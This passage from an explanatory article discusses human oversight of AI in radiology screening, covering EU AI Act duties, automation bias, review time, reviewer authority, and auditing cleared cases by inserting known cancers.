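Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

These requirements address some of the failures above, especially the lack of training and clear authority at Kenwood. Awareness of automation bias is a weaker safeguard. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns that the bias can damage people's ability to exercise oversight. It also describes the opposite problem, algorithmic aversion, in which people reject information from a machine even when it could help. Article 14 doesn't specify which cases a person must read, so a service that shows people only the cases the model flags could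 arguably comply even if nobody checks the cases the model clears.

### What makes review effective

People seem less likely to over-rely on a model's answer when they read the image before seeing it. Kunar tested this with students who searched for cancers in mammograms, a tenth of which contained one. The students missed fewer cancers when the computer's marks appeared after their own search than when they appeared with the image, and they raised no more false alarms. Making the marks optional worked less well, because students asked for them in only 34% of cases. Kunar also cites eye-tracking evidence that people search less of an image when they know marks will follow, so readers may need to record their first reading as a decision.

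Reviewers also need enough time. In the Swedish experiment, the average without AI was 21 seconds per case. At that rate, reviewing the 3,751 flags in the invented programme would take about 22 hours, and reviewing all 10,000 cases would take about 58. These figures cover the decision to flag or clear but not the written report. But time alone isn't enough. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, note that forcing people to wait before answering has failed to eliminate the low-prevalence effect.

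Reviewers who can overrule the model also need control over the actions that follow its alerts. At Kenwood, the reviewers could cancel an alert in the software but couldn't stop someone else from acting on it. In a clinic, the equivalent would be a radiologist who dismisses a flag after the system has already sent the patient a recall letter.

Finally, someone has to audit the cases the model clears. Rereading a random sample is slow because, by the earlier estimate, there are about 520 cleared cases for every miss. In the invented programme, a 10% sample would have a 28% chance of containing none of the 12 misses. Following patients through a cancer registry finds more misses, but only after the disease has been diagnosed.

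Inserting known cases, as Evans and colleagues did, gives a faster measure. If a hospital put 50 known cancers through the whole system, a model with 88% sensitivity would clear about six before any person saw them, and the hospital could count how many more the reviewers missed. Airports already project fake weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags to monitor and train screeners.

Inserting known cases may also keep reviewers alert. In experiments with students searching for letters, Becker and colleagues found that adding extra targets, with feedback, improved detection of the rare real ones without increasing false alarms. The benefit depended on the extra targets resembling the real ones, so inserted lung nodules might do little to help reviewers detect a collapsed lung. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people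 read each image. The evidence therefore supports using inserted cases to measure misses more than using them to replace a second reader.
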